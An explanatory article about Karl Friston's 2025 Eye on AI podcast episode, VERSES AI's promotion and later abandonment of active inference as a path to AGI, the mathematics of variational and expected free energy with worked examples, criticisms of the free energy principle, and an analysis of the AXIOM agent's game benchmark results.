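# Karl Friston on Eye on AI: active inference as a path to AGI

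## What was the interview about, and who was behind it?

"How the Free Energy Principle Could Rewrite AI" is episode 302 of Eye on AI, an interview podcast about artificial intelligence. It came out on 19 November 2025 and runs for about 63 minutes. The journalist Craig S. Smith talks with the neuroscientist Karl Friston about Friston's theory of the brain, the free energy principle, and the AI systems engineers might build on it. The principle holds that anything that persists as a distinct system behaves as if it kept its sensory surprise low. Active inference is the account of perception, learning and action that follows from it.

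At the time, Friston was also the scientific head of VERSES AI, a Vancouver company that built software agents based on active inference. For two years, VERSES had promoted the approach as a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Seven months after the interview, the company stopped all AI work.

Smith was a New York Times correspondent for many years. Eye on A.I. describes its aim as putting incremental advances into a broader context. Alternatives to the dominant kind of AI were a theme of the show that autumn. For example, three episodes before Eye on A.I.'s *#302 Karl Friston* (2025), it ran "Why the Future of AI Won't Be Built on Transformers". AGNTCY, which promotes an "open Internet of Agents", sponsored the Friston episode and several neighbouring ones on other subjects.

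Friston is a professor at University College London. His biography in the Fields Institute's *Distinguished Lecture Series* credits him with inventing three brain imaging methods, including statistical parametric mapping, which identifies the parts of a scanned brain that respond to a task. Schizophrenia research motivated much of that work. His reputation as an imaging scientist therefore neither depends on the free energy principle nor counts as evidence for it.

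### The episode's claims

The episode sets active inference against the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. Developers train a transformer on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Active inference begins with a generative model: an agent's probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce what it observes. Take a warehouse robot. Its camera delivers only pixels, and the hidden causes are the shelves, boxes and people in front of it. The robot's generative model holds probabilities for where those things are, how they move and what pixels each arrangement would produce, so the robot can work backwards from the pixels to the likeliest arrangement. (The industry also calls language models "generative", but there the word only means that they generate text.)

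The claims below follow the programme's published summary, in its order. The wording is not Friston's.

1. Transformers face limits of scale and reliability.
2. One principle covers prediction, perception and action. An engineer would not need a separate theory for each.
3. An agent can carry explicit uncertainty instead of making overconfident guesses. Language models work with probabilities too, but theirs are probabilities of the next token. The claim here concerns probabilities about the state of the world.
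4. An agent can keep learning without "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill when it trains on a new one.
5. An agent can grow and prune its own model, adding parts when the existing ones do not account for what it observes and dropping parts that it does not need. The technical name is structure learning.
6. Language and meaning need embodiment. A system has to interact with the real world before its words can refer to anything in it.
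7. AXIOM, the game-playing agent that VERSES published in May 2025, can work beside or beneath a language model. Its explicit uncertainty could then reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, in work where mistakes are costly.

Eye on A.I. adds that tests of these ideas are already under way in logistics, robotics and autonomous agents.

The list ends with a more modest claim than it begins with. An architecture that sits beneath a language model supplements the transformer, whereas the episode's title and opening lines describe moving beyond it. Some of the claims are also easier to check than others. An experimenter with access to the agent could quickly measure whether it keeps its old skills while it learns new ones, but philosophers have argued for decades about whether meaning needs a body.

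AXIOM plays video games, so the natural comparison is with deep reinforcement learning, the established method in that field, rather than with a language model. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network plays, receives points, and adjusts its connections so that the moves that led to points become more likely. It usually needs a great many rounds of play, which is why claims about learning from little data matter so much to VERSES.

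### Friston's stake in VERSES

The programme introduced Friston as an "advisor to Verses AI", which understates his role. He became chief scientist on 1 December 2022, as VERSES AI announced in *Karl Friston joins VERSES as Chief Scientist to Lead New Era* (2022), and the company still called him "our Chief Scientist" in a newsletter from the month of the interview.

He also stood to gain financially if the technology under discussion did well. According to VERSES AI's *VERSES Renews Agreement with Chief Scientist Karl Friston to Continue Innovation* (2024), the company extended his exclusive contract for several years in December 2024 and added incentives tied to research breakthroughs and his contributions to Genius, its main product. He is also one of thirteen inventors on a VERSES patent, Petersen, Heins and colleagues (2025), *Method and system for specifying an active inference based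 agent*, which covers a way to set up such an agent in ordinary language. A listener who heard him described only as an "advisor" would not have known about this financial interest.

This is a reason to look for outside evidence, but it doesn't suggest that Friston argued in bad faith. He had developed the theory as neuroscience before VERSES hired him. In a conversation VERSES AI published in August 2025, he gave what he called a "more banal" reason for working with the company: "all my students grew up and left me", and VERSES was paying most of them.

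### The 2023 appeal to OpenAI

The programme's summary mentions the future of AI but not AGI. The AGI claim comes from VERSES' publicity, and its boldest version dates from 19 December 2023, when the company published an open letter to OpenAI's board in The New York Times. VERSES also put up a billboard outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. DailyAI's *VERSES claims AGI breakthrough in open letter to OpenAI* (2023) reported that the billboard read "Got AGI? Would you like to?"

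The letter invoked a promise in OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles. OpenAI had written that it feared a late race to AGI with no time for safety precautions, so if a value-aligned and safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. In *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI*, VERSES AI's founder and chief executive, Gabriel René, wrote, "We believe VERSES qualifies for your assistance."

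René began by quoting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. When someone at an event in Cambridge on 1 November 2023 asked Altman whether language models were the right approach to AGI, he answered, "We need another breakthrough." René then announced a breakthrough, writing that VERSES believed it had dealt with the "tractability problem" of probabilistic AI.

The problem is real, because an agent that reasons exactly about hidden causes may have to weigh every combination of them, and thirty causes that are each either present or absent give more than a billion combinations. René wrote that VERSES could now build agents that worked in real time and at scale. He claimed that they needed orders of magnitude less data than deep learning, which trains the many-layered neural networks used in both language models and deep reinforcement learning, and that people would find them easier to understand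 and govern. He presented the approach as a complement to language models, as the podcast did two years later.

The letter offered little to back this up, and Wright (2023), in *Claiming 'significant breakthrough,' AI company seeks support from OpenAI*, observed that it was short on technical detail. VERSES was also inconsistent about what it had achieved. In the letter, it said its agents were "matching and often surpassing the performance of state-of-the-art deep learning", but in a press release the same day, *VERSES Identifies New Path to AGI and Extends Invitation to OpenAI* (VERSES AI, 2023), it said they "may soon be able to" do so, with validation tests to follow in the coming months.

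VERSES also did not meet the condition it invoked. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, summarises OpenAI's pledge as a promise to help projects "nearing completion". René conceded in the letter that VERSES was "still in the early stages". That is not close to completion even under a loose definition of AGI, and Wright defined it strictly, as a system able to match or outperform humans in virtually any cognitive task.

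Friston had a narrower part in the announcement than René. The press release quotes him on the possibility of "modeling any physical system as an Active Inference agent", while the passages about AGI and superintelligence come from René and the company.

VERSES AI's *VERSES Digital Brain Featured in WIRED and Popular Mechanics* (2025) quotes François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles for measuring progress towards general intelligence. Chollet called the work "very original" and wrote that its general goals matched what he saw as the most important problems on the way to AGI. He has no obvious reason to flatter VERSES, but his endorsement supports the company's choice of problems and isn't evidence that it has solved them. A month before the podcast, René argued in the company's newsletter that today's models stop learning once training ends, while living things continue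 to learn.

### The end of VERSES' AI work

VERSES marketed Genius, a platform for businesses that need to make predictions and decisions under uncertainty. Sales stayed small. Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Q2 2026 earnings summary* lists a working capital deficit of $9.37 million, meaning the company's short-term debts exceeded its short-term assets by that amount. Revenue in the following quarter was $417,932.

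On 3 November 2025, sixteen days before Smith's interview came out, VERSES AI announced job cuts, furloughs and deferred executive salaries. It had also arranged to raise CAD$14 million from institutional investors outside the United States, according to TipRanks' *VERSES AI Announces Workforce Reduction and Funding Plan* (2025). A second round of cuts followed on 16 January 2026, affecting about half of the staff, according to VERSES AI's *VERSES® Restructures to Focus on Core Target Market* (2026).

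In February the founders left: René stepped down as chief executive and Dan Mapes as brand ambassador, and both gave up their board seats, according to BriefGlance's *VERSES AI Shakes Up Leadership as Founders Exit, Interim CEO Takes Helm*. David T. Scott, a former interim marketing chief at Amazon's cloud business, became interim chief executive. The company looked to finance, especially portfolio management, for its first real income. It still had its larger ambition, and was applying AXIOM to ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of Chollet's benchmark, according to Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Status update summary* from the same month.

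On 18 June 2026, before either plan had time to work, VERSES AI (2026) announced that it would end its AI research and development and look for another business. The board cited the company's limited capital, the state of the capital markets and of product development, and the time still needed to reach revenue. Scott said that four months of "exhaustive fundraising efforts", including attempts at a merger and asset sales, had failed.

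The same announcement included three resignations. The chief operating officer and the chief technology officer left after disagreements with the board, partly over unpaid wages. Friston also resigned, and the company gave no reason. The next day, the exchange Cboe Canada suspended trading in the shares and began a 90-day review of the listing. Stockwatch's *Verses AI suspended by Cboe* (2026) shows a last price of C$0.38, down from C$1.45 on the day of the January cuts.

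VERSES's shortage of capital doesn't show whether active inference is sound, because a company with a sound theory can fail for lack of money, and one with a false theory can last for years if it is well funded. The board's remark about product development is the closest thing here to evidence about the science, since a method that worked easily might have produced something to sell sooner. But poor management, a badly chosen market or a change of plan can also delay products, and VERSES replaced its leadership and narrowed its market within a few months. The investors who turned Scott down may have doubted the theory, but they may equally have been put off by the company's accounts.

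A proper test would give an active inference agent and a rival the same task, with equal data and computing power, and compare how they did. A magazine feature or a kind word from Chollet doesn't meet that standard either.

VERSES' closure did not end commercial work on active inference or Friston's connection with it. Friston co-founded a second company, Stanhope AI, with the neuroscientist Rosalyn Moran. It began in 2023 as a spin-out from University College London and King's College London. Paladin Capital Group's *Funding supports development of adaptive artificial intelligence for the physical world*, which is an investor's announcement and so not a neutral source, describes new funding for Stanhope, interest from defence and aerospace organisations, and field trials planned for 2026.

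Researchers still argue about the theory much as before. In September 2026 Maxwell Ramstead, a philosopher who co-founded the firm Noumenal Labs, gave an introductory lecture on the free energy principle in the Netherlands. His abstract, in the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026), describes the principle as potentially "extremely useful" and as polarizing. He wrote that in some respects it "has yet to live up to the hype".

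## How does active inference work?

An active inference agent assigns probabilities to possible states of the world, revises them as observations come in, and uses them to decide what to do. Variational free energy measures how badly its current beliefs fit what it has observed, and expected free energy scores its plans. The mathematics of variational free energy is standard Bayesian statistics, and hardly anyone disputes it. Critics have focused on expected free energy and on the free energy principle itself.

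### Surprise and variational free energy

Suppose the warehouse robot has to work out whether a closed box is full or empty, using a weight sensor that sometimes beeps. The hidden state, s, is whether the box is full or empty, and the observation, o, is the beep. The robot's generative model holds the probability of each state before any reading, p(s), and the probability that each state would produce a beep, p(o|s). Multiplying the two gives p(o,s), the probability that the state and the observation occur together.

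Surprise is −ln p(o), the negative natural logarithm of the observation's probability under the model. An observation with a probability of 1 has a surprise of 0, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprise of 4.6 nats. A nat is about 1.44 bits.

To compute p(o) exactly, the robot has to add up p(o,s) over every possible hidden state. One box gives two terms, but each further box on the same scale doubles the number, which is the tractability problem from René's letter. When the hidden quantities vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral that usually has no exact solution. So the agent keeps approximate beliefs, q(s), and computes the variational free energy instead:

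F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

E_q means an average over the hidden states, weighted by the agent's own beliefs. Everything in the formula is available to the agent, because it needs only those beliefs and the generative model. To see what F has to do with surprise, split p(o,s) into p(s|o) × p(o). Here p(s|o) is the exact posterior, the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the states once the observation is in. Then:

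F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The last term is surprise. The rest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets match, so F is never smaller than surprise. Once the beep has sounded, its surprise is fixed, so any change in the agent's beliefs that lowers F must bring them closer to the exact answer, even though the agent never computes that answer.

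In a numerical example, the box is equally likely to be full or empty, and the sensor beeps with probability 0.8 if the box is full and 0.2 if it is empty. The probability of a beep is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so its surprise is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If the robot hears the beep and leaves its beliefs at 50:50, F is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.916. If it instead updates them by Bayes' rule to 80:20 in favour of full, F falls to 0.693.

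| Belief in full : empty after the beep | Surprise | Divergence from exact posterior | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.916 |
| 80:20 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 100:0 | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.916 |

Jumping to certainty that the box is full gives exactly the same F here as ignoring the beep. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) splits F another way, into a penalty for explaining the observation badly and a penalty for moving far from one's earlier beliefs. Certainty explains the beep better than an 80:20 belief does, but the penalty for the larger change in belief outweighs the improvement.

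That lends some support to the podcast's claim about explicit uncertainty, but the robot's confidence is only as reliable as its model. If the sensor has worn out and now beeps for 40% of empty boxes, a robot that still assumes 20% will be overconfident, however thoroughly it minimises F. Approximation adds further error. For example, an agent that keeps one probability for each box, instead of one for every combination of boxes, loses track of any connections between them.

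Learning follows the same rule more slowly. The robot updates its belief about each box, and over many boxes it can also adjust its estimate of how often the sensor beeps.

### From beliefs to plans

Perception lowers free energy by changing beliefs to fit observations, and action can lower it by changing observations to fit beliefs. The 2022 textbook *Active Inference*, by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, treats the two as complementary. The theory explains movement using predictions about the body instead of motor commands. The brain predicts the feeling of a raised arm, and reflexes raise the arm until the feeling matches the prediction.

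Planning needs something more. F depends on an observation, and a plan's observations haven't happened yet. As Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025), in *Five Fristonian Formulae*, explain, free energy can't decide between futures that nobody has observed, so the agent uses expected free energy:

G(plan) = −(expected log preference) − (expected information gain)

Plans with lower expected free energy are better. The agent's prior preferences are the probabilities it assigns to outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it is built to seek. A designer who wants a robot to keep its battery charged gives "battery charged" a high probability and "battery flat" a low one. These probabilities play the role that reward plays in reinforcement learning, and badly chosen ones are a safety problem for the same reason that badly chosen rewards are. Information gain is the divergence between the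 agent's beliefs after and before an observation, averaged over the observations the plan might bring.

Before any beep, the robot's beliefs about whether the box is full are 50:50. It can open the lid and look, or it can wait. In this example, its preferences concern only the actions themselves, not whether the box is full. Looking takes effort and has a log preference of −1, while waiting has a log preference of −0.5. A fully reliable look removes all the uncertainty, a gain of 0.693 nats.

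- Looking: 1 − 0.693 = 0.307
- Waiting: 0.5 − 0 = 0.5

The robot looks, although waiting has the better immediate payoff. (Some versions choose at random, with a probability proportional to e^(−G) for each plan. That robot would look about 55% of the time.)

The robot would wait instead if looking were no more reliable than the weight sensor, because looking would then gain only 0.193 nats of information and score 0.807. It would also wait after one good look, because a second would reveal nothing new. In general, an active inference agent seeks information only while it expects to learn something. AXIOM, the game-playing system from VERSES, plans with this kind of score.

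This is less of an advantage over reward than it seems. Suppose the robot must later say whether the box is full, and it gets 10 points for a correct answer but loses 1 point for looking. Guessing blind earns 5 points on average, and looking first earns 9. An ordinary reward-maximiser that plans two steps ahead will therefore look, with no separate term for curiosity. Millidge and colleagues note that reinforcement learning researchers have also often added information gain to their agents' objectives.

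The two behave differently when the information has no later use. If nobody will ever ask about the box, the reward-maximiser waits, but the active inference robot still gives up some reward to look, because its bonus depends only on how much it learns. This can help in a new environment, where an agent can't foresee what it will need to know and planning many steps ahead takes a lot of computation. It can also waste effort on facts that don't matter.

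### Can an experiment refute the free energy principle?

None of these formulas requires the free energy principle, so an engineer could adopt them just because they work. The textbook describes two routes to active inference. The "low road" starts from the idea of the brain as an inference machine. The "high road", which is where the free energy principle belongs, starts from the question of how living things persist.

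In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues start with any system that changes under regular forces and random jolts but keeps returning to a characteristic set of states, as body temperature keeps returning to about 37 degrees. They also assume a statistical boundary between the system and its surroundings, which means that anyone who knew the boundary's state completely would learn nothing more about the inside by looking outside. They argue that one can then read the system's internal states as encoding beliefs about the outside world, and its behaviour as lowering free energy. The system behaves as if it were calculating, though it need not calculate anything.

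Friston and his co-authors call the free energy principle "(almost) tautological" and say it is not a falsifiable theory about how things behave. They compare it to Hamilton's principle of least action in physics, which doesn't explain how to throw a ball but can be used to calculate the ball's path from the details of a particular throw. The free energy principle likewise yields predictions only when combined with a specific generative model, and choosing a model commits the researcher to a theory that can be falsified.

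The comparison partly answers the charge of unfalsifiability, since nobody rejects least action for being unfalsifiable. But physicists value least action because it led to so many successful predictions, and it's fair to ask whether the free energy principle has earned the same standing. The psychologists Sun and Firestone raised this question in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*. They wrote that calling the principle a framework may be correct, but the claim that it covers everything about the mind can still be false. They compared it to behaviourism. Reinforcement isn't a hypothesis either, yet psychologists came to reject the thesis that reinforcement explains all behaviour.

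A mathematical principle can also contain mathematical errors, or hold for fewer systems than its supporters think. Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley examined simple linear systems and found an ambiguity in how earlier papers described the motion of a system's most probable state. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted that the results were accurate but replied that the critics had misinterpreted how surprise relates to free energy, and that the principle still holds.

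The free energy principle applies to everything that persists, including a transformer running in a data centre, so it can't favour one AI design over another. How well an active inference agent plays a game depends on its generative model and algorithms, and a poor result wouldn't count against the principle. Friston makes a similar point in the textbook's preface, where he writes that first principles "do not help very much" in explaining how a particular brain works, and that getting the generative model right is "the big challenge".

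### The dark room

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses why, if agents avoid surprise, they don't find a dark, silent room and stay there. It is written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

Friston answered that surprise depends on the agent's model. Little happens in a dark room, but an animal whose model predicts light, food and company will find the room very surprising and leave. Some cave animals stay in the dark because they have evolved a model that predicts it.

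Thornton, the information theorist, saw a dilemma here. If an agent can have any model, anything it does counts as avoiding surprise, so the theory is true by definition. If it has no model, the theory predicts that it will go to the dark room. Friston accepted the circularity ("The tautology here is deliberate") and compared it to natural selection, where the fit are those that survive.

Eight years later, Sun and Firestone's *The Dark Room Problem* made the same point against predictive processing, the wider family of theories in which the brain works to reduce its prediction errors. They argued that hunger won't drive such an agent out of an empty, dark room, because the agent could predict that it will get hungrier and then die. Saying that people leave because they predict they won't linger in dark rooms is either false or so flexible that it would explain any behaviour, just as one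 could say that people dance because they predict they won't stand still.

Friston, Clark and Sander Van de Cruys replied in *Controlled Optimism*, proposing that organisms hold optimistic predictions, such as that their blood sugar will be adequate even in a famine, so confidently that contrary evidence doesn't change them. The organism then acts to make the predictions come true. A hunger striker can override these predictions because a political commitment temporarily carries more confidence than the signals from the stomach. The three insisted that this is testable because, once a researcher has specified an organism, its environment and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimising prediction error over the long term.

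In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues relied on information gain. An agent that lowers *expected* free energy will leave the room to learn about the world, even if that temporarily increases surprise. They conceded that this might not explain the details of riding rollercoasters or reading poetry.

Sun and Firestone objected that a prediction is optimistic only if it matches what the agent wants, so optimism brings back the desires that the theory was supposed to replace with predictions. They also pointed out that gloomy predictions don't fulfil themselves. For example, someone who expects to drink too much tonight may take less cash and ask friends to keep watch. Curiosity also doesn't explain why people replay a favourite song, or why a dying patient takes one last trip.

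Their point about desires seems right, and it is hard to see how the theory could work without something like them. But the point is a much weaker objection to active inference as engineering. An artificial agent that uses the plan score keeps what it expects separate from what it prefers. It can predict that a plan will end badly, give that outcome a low preference, and choose another plan, just as the cautious drinker does. A designer can get it out of a dark room by writing preferences that dark rooms don't satisfy. But then the designer has supplied the goal, as a reinforcement learning engineer would by writing a reward.

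In *What do predictive coders want?*, the philosopher Colin Klein writes that the principle might avoid the dark room problem, but only by becoming a highly idealised model, and so literally false of the world.

### Does the plan score follow from free energy?

One of active inference's main attractions is that expected free energy includes curiosity. Other designs often add a curiosity bonus because it helps, whereas Friston's theory is supposed to derive one from first principles. The usual argument is a reductio. Everything about an agent, including how it chooses plans, must change to minimise free energy. The agent must therefore expect to choose the plans that minimise free energy in the future, since otherwise it would not be a free-energy-minimising agent.

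Millidge and colleagues accepted this reasoning for the sake of argument and asked which formula it leads to. They applied variational free energy to a future moment under a given plan and averaged over the observations that might arrive. The result included information gain, but with the opposite sign. Ordinary free energy includes a penalty for large changes from earlier beliefs, so it penalizes learning a lot. By their account, an agent using this direct extension would pursue its preferences while exploring as little as possible.

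They showed that expected free energy equals the direct extension minus the information gain. The robot's curiosity comes from subtracting that gain. In the box example, adding it back gives 1 for looking and 0.5 for waiting, so the robot chooses the lower value and waits.

Their other argument concerns bounds. Variational free energy is useful because it is never lower than surprise, so reducing it limits how large surprise can be. The direct extension keeps this property for future observations. Expected free energy is usually lower than the corresponding quantity (0.307 against 1 for the robot's look), so reducing it doesn't limit how large that quantity can be.

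The three authors disputed the claim about the score's origin but didn't tell anyone to stop using it. They offered a replacement that measures the gap between the future an agent predicts and the future it wants. The replacement has the same information gain term, and an agent can use it for both perception and planning. They worked in discrete time steps and left open whether a deeper link exists in the continuous-time version of the theory.

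All three also co-wrote *Curious Inferences*, which says that the exploratory terms "arise naturally" from the mathematics and are not added ad hoc. The two positions are consistent only if "naturally" means that curiosity follows once someone has chosen expected free energy as the score. That weakens the reply to the dark room problem, since a critic can ask why an agent that minimises free energy should have that score.

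One defence of the score draws on theories outside the free energy principle. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) connects it with Bayesian decision theory, which is about choosing well under uncertainty, and with optimal experimental design, which is about choosing the most informative observation. Both are respectable foundations, but simply adding the two parts assumes that one nat of information is worth exactly one unit of log preference, and neither theory alone sets that ratio.

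*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten and van de Laar, 2026) gives a more direct answer. It adds "epistemic priors" to the generative model, which are extra terms that make informative plans more probable from the start. Minimising ordinary variational free energy on the enlarged model then gives the expected free energy of the plans plus a complexity term. Planning becomes the same kind of inference as perception, and in the paper's experiments the priors produced information-seeking behaviour. This shows that the two formulas are compatible, but not quite that free energy minimisation requires curiosity, because the curiosity enters with the added priors, and a sceptic can ask where those come from.

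The foundations of expected free energy were still unsettled in 2024, when *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* compared the versions in use. All of them follow from a single root definition in one setting, but nobody had yet justified that definition. The justification available in the other setting covers only two of the versions.

The setting that recovers every version also restricts an agent's preferences over observations, which must be compatible with its model of how the world produces those observations. For example, the weight sensor beeps for 80% of full boxes and 20% of empty ones. No mixture of boxes can make it beep more than 80% of the time, so a designer could not consistently give the robot a preference for hearing a beep 95% of the time.

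## Can active inference compete with deep learning?

The best evidence that active inference can compete with deep learning comes from VERSES' game-playing agent, AXIOM. In six of ten simple games, AXIOM scored higher on average than two strong deep reinforcement learning agents after the same short period of play, and its model was much smaller than theirs. But VERSES made the games itself, and AXIOM's engineers gave it a good deal of knowledge about objects beforehand. The bonus for gaining information, the most distinctive part of active inference, lowered AXIOM's average score more often than it raised it.

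### How AXIOM works

A mixture model explains data by sorting them into components, which are groups with their own typical values. A mixture model of the heights in a primary school, for example, might end up with one component for each year group. AXIOM combines four mixture models. In Explode, a game in which the player slides a bucket along the bottom of the screen to catch falling bombs, they work roughly like this:

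1. The slot model groups pixels into objects. It treats every pixel as a colour and a position, and looks for the patches that best account for them, such as a bucket and two bombs.
2. The identity model sorts the objects into types by colour and shape, so that whatever AXIOM learns about one bomb applies to the next.
3. The transition model holds a library of simple laws of motion, such as "falls" or "drifts left", which all objects share. Each law is linear, so AXIOM approximates a complicated path by switching from one law to another.
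4. The recurrent model learns when to switch. From an object's type, position and speed, the nearest other object and the player's last action, it predicts which law comes next and whether the player will gain or lose a point.

AXIOM builds these models as it plays. For each new observation y, it works out how probable each existing component makes that observation. If the best log probability reaches a threshold, AXIOM assigns the observation to that component and adjusts the component to fit. Otherwise it adds a new one, up to a fixed maximum. The threshold is

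τ = ln p₀(y) + ln α

where p₀(y) is the probability density under a blank component and α is a setting that controls how readily the model grows. Suppose the blank component gives 0.01 and α is 0.1. The threshold is then ln 0.001, or −6.9. If the best existing component gives only 0.0005, its score is −7.6, and AXIOM adds a component.

A single event can create a component, so near-duplicates accumulate in the recurrent model. Every 500 frames, AXIOM tries merging similar pairs, and it keeps a merge if the smaller model predicts rewards and changes of motion at least as well. For example, if the player has missed a ball at three places along the bottom of the screen and lost a point each time, merging the three components gives one rule for the whole stretch, including places where the ball has never landed.

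To choose a move, AXIOM simulates 512 sequences of 32 moves, three times each, makes the first move of the best sequence and then plans again. A sequence's score is its predicted reward plus 0.1 times its information gain, with later steps counting slightly less. The engineers chose the 0.1 themselves. The rewards are the game's points, as they are for a reinforcement learning agent. (The developers' main formula subtracts the information gain, which would make the agent avoid learning, but this looks like a misprint because their planning algorithm adds it.)

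AXIOM updates its components once per frame using exact formulas, and it doesn't store old frames to train on. It has no neural network and doesn't use gradient descent, the usual way of training one, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's connections to reduce its errors.

### The test on ten games

In early 2024, VERSES aimed to match the best methods on Atari 100k, a standard test of learning from little data, with a tenth of the usual play. Atari 100k allows about two hours per game, so the target was about twelve minutes.

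VERSES published its AXIOM results on a different test, Gameworld 10k. Its researchers made the ten games with help from a large language model, and some are close to Atari classics. Bounce is a version of Pong, Impact of Breakout and Cross of Freeway. VERSES said it had replaced Atari's accidental quirks with "designed regularities" that match common intuitions about objects and causes. That is a reasonable way to test whether such intuitions help an agent, but it favours an agent that has them built in. According to *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025), AXIOM assumes separate objects that seldom interact and move in linear pieces, "the kind found in arcade game environments".

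The developers compared AXIOM with BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), which learns directly what moves lead to reward, and with Google DeepMind's DreamerV3, which trains a neural network to predict the game and practises inside its predictions. Each agent played each game for 10,000 steps, starting from raw pixels, in ten runs with different random seeds. The table gives the average total reward and its standard deviation across the runs. The last column shows results for a version of AXIOM that plans without information gain.

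| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 ± 19 | −90 ± 5 | −114 ± 20 | −71 ± 16 |
| Bounce | 27 ± 13 | −1 ± 15 | 14 ± 16 | 8 ± 19 |
| Cross | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | −27 ± 8 | −7 ± 3 |
| Drive | −49 ± 4 | −37 ± 6 | −45 ± 6 | −32 ± 2 |
| Explode | 180 ± 30 | 101 ± 13 | 35 ± 59 | 190 ± 16 |
| Fruits | 182 ± 21 | 86 ± 15 | 60 ± 7 | 200 ± 20 |
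| Gold | 190 ± 18 | −26 ± 12 | −21 ± 10 | 207 ± 17 |
| Hunt | 206 ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 | 216 ± 11 |
| Impact | 189 ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 | 181 ± 72 |
| Jump | −55 ± 9 | −96 ± 17 | −55 ± 17 | −43 ± 26 |

AXIOM has the highest average of the three agents in six games, ties with the better rival in Aviate and Jump, and trails both rivals in Cross and Drive. The developers wrote that it beat its rivals or was "on par" with them in every game. That is too generous, because in Drive AXIOM is 12 points behind BBF, with standard deviations of only 4 and 6. Its lead over DreamerV3 in Impact is small compared with the spread in scores.

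The results for Gold and Hunt are much more impressive. The developers ran BBF and DreamerV3 on both games for 100,000 steps. In Hunt, BBF eventually reached the level that AXIOM had reached in a tenth of the time, while DreamerV3 made no measurable progress. In Gold, both learned but levelled off below AXIOM.

AXIOM's model had between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, depending on the game, compared with 6.47 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating the model took 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. But planning added at least 252 milliseconds, so a full step took AXIOM longer than BBF, which doesn't plan, though less time than DreamerV3.

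*Verses' AXIOM* (Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal, 2025) repeated the test for AXIOM and DreamerV3 but not for BBF. AXIOM's averages were close to the original ones. It led in seven games, and DreamerV3 led in Cross, Drive and, this time, Impact (204 against 188). AXIOM also took less than half as long per step as DreamerV3 in eight games. The paper describes its work as an independent validation, although Agrawal was a research assistant at VERSES.

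VERSES wrote in a press release that its technology could learn from "fewer than 3,200 steps". In the rerun, AXIOM reached its final level within 2,950 steps in seven games, but took between about 4,500 and 5,800 in the other three.

### Does the advantage come from active inference?

The developers also removed parts of AXIOM to see what each contributed. Without information gain, its average rose in eight of the ten games, though often by less than the spread between runs. This version beat both rivals in nine games, compared with six for the full version.

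One of those nine wins is misleading. In Cross, the player loses a point whenever a car hits it. The agent without information gain got the best score in the table because it more or less stopped trying to cross the road after a few collisions. The full agent kept exploring, but it sought out more collisions because they were informative.

The developers argue that information gain matters mainly in the first few hundred steps, and that it should help more in games where rewards are harder to find. That is plausible, since curiosity probably helps little in a game that people can master within minutes. But it remains a prediction, and in these games the bonus for information gain mostly lowered scores.

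Growing and merging components did much more for AXIOM. Without merging, its average fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt, the two games where the player can roam freely and has to apply what it learns in one spot to the rest of the screen. This is good evidence for the podcast's claim that an agent can usefully grow and prune its own model. But merging too early can hurt. In Cross, AXIOM did better without merging (−34 against −68), because early mergers made the safe parts of the road seem familiar and left the cars as the most interesting thing to investigate.

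AXIOM also did better in a version where the engineers set by hand, for each game, how close two objects must be to affect each other. Its average score rose in nine of the ten games, and it beat both rivals in all ten.

Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from knowledge about objects and from a model that can change its own size. Deep learning can use objects too. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* presents OC-STORM, a deep reinforcement learning agent that represents objects explicitly to learn from less data. Unlike AXIOM, OC-STORM relies on a pretrained vision model and a few labelled frames. Still, comparing AXIOM with OC-STORM would tell us more about active inference than comparing it with BBF, which has to learn that there are objects at all.

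### Learning without forgetting

The podcast's summary describes an agent that keeps learning without losing its old skills. The obvious test is to train an agent on Explode, then on Gold, and then check whether it can still play Explode. AXIOM's developers trained it on each game separately, so their results don't show whether it keeps its old skills.

The developers did change the appearance of each game halfway through. When squares became circles and triangles, AXIOM's performance barely changed, because its identity model matched the new shapes to the old types. When the colours changed, it often mistook familiar objects for new ones, and its score dropped before recovering. The neural networks coped about as well. Both handled the new shapes. DreamerV3's score sometimes dropped and recovered after a colour change, while BBF showed no effect from either change. The developers suspect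 that BBF had learned too little by then for its score to fall much.

There are reasons to expect AXIOM to forget less than a neural network. Adding a component leaves most of the old ones unchanged, and a law of motion never changes once AXIOM has added it to the library. Training a neural network on a new task alters connections that the old task relied on. But merging components could blur what AXIOM learned earlier, and the number of components is limited, so it would take an experiment to find out whether AXIOM does forget less.

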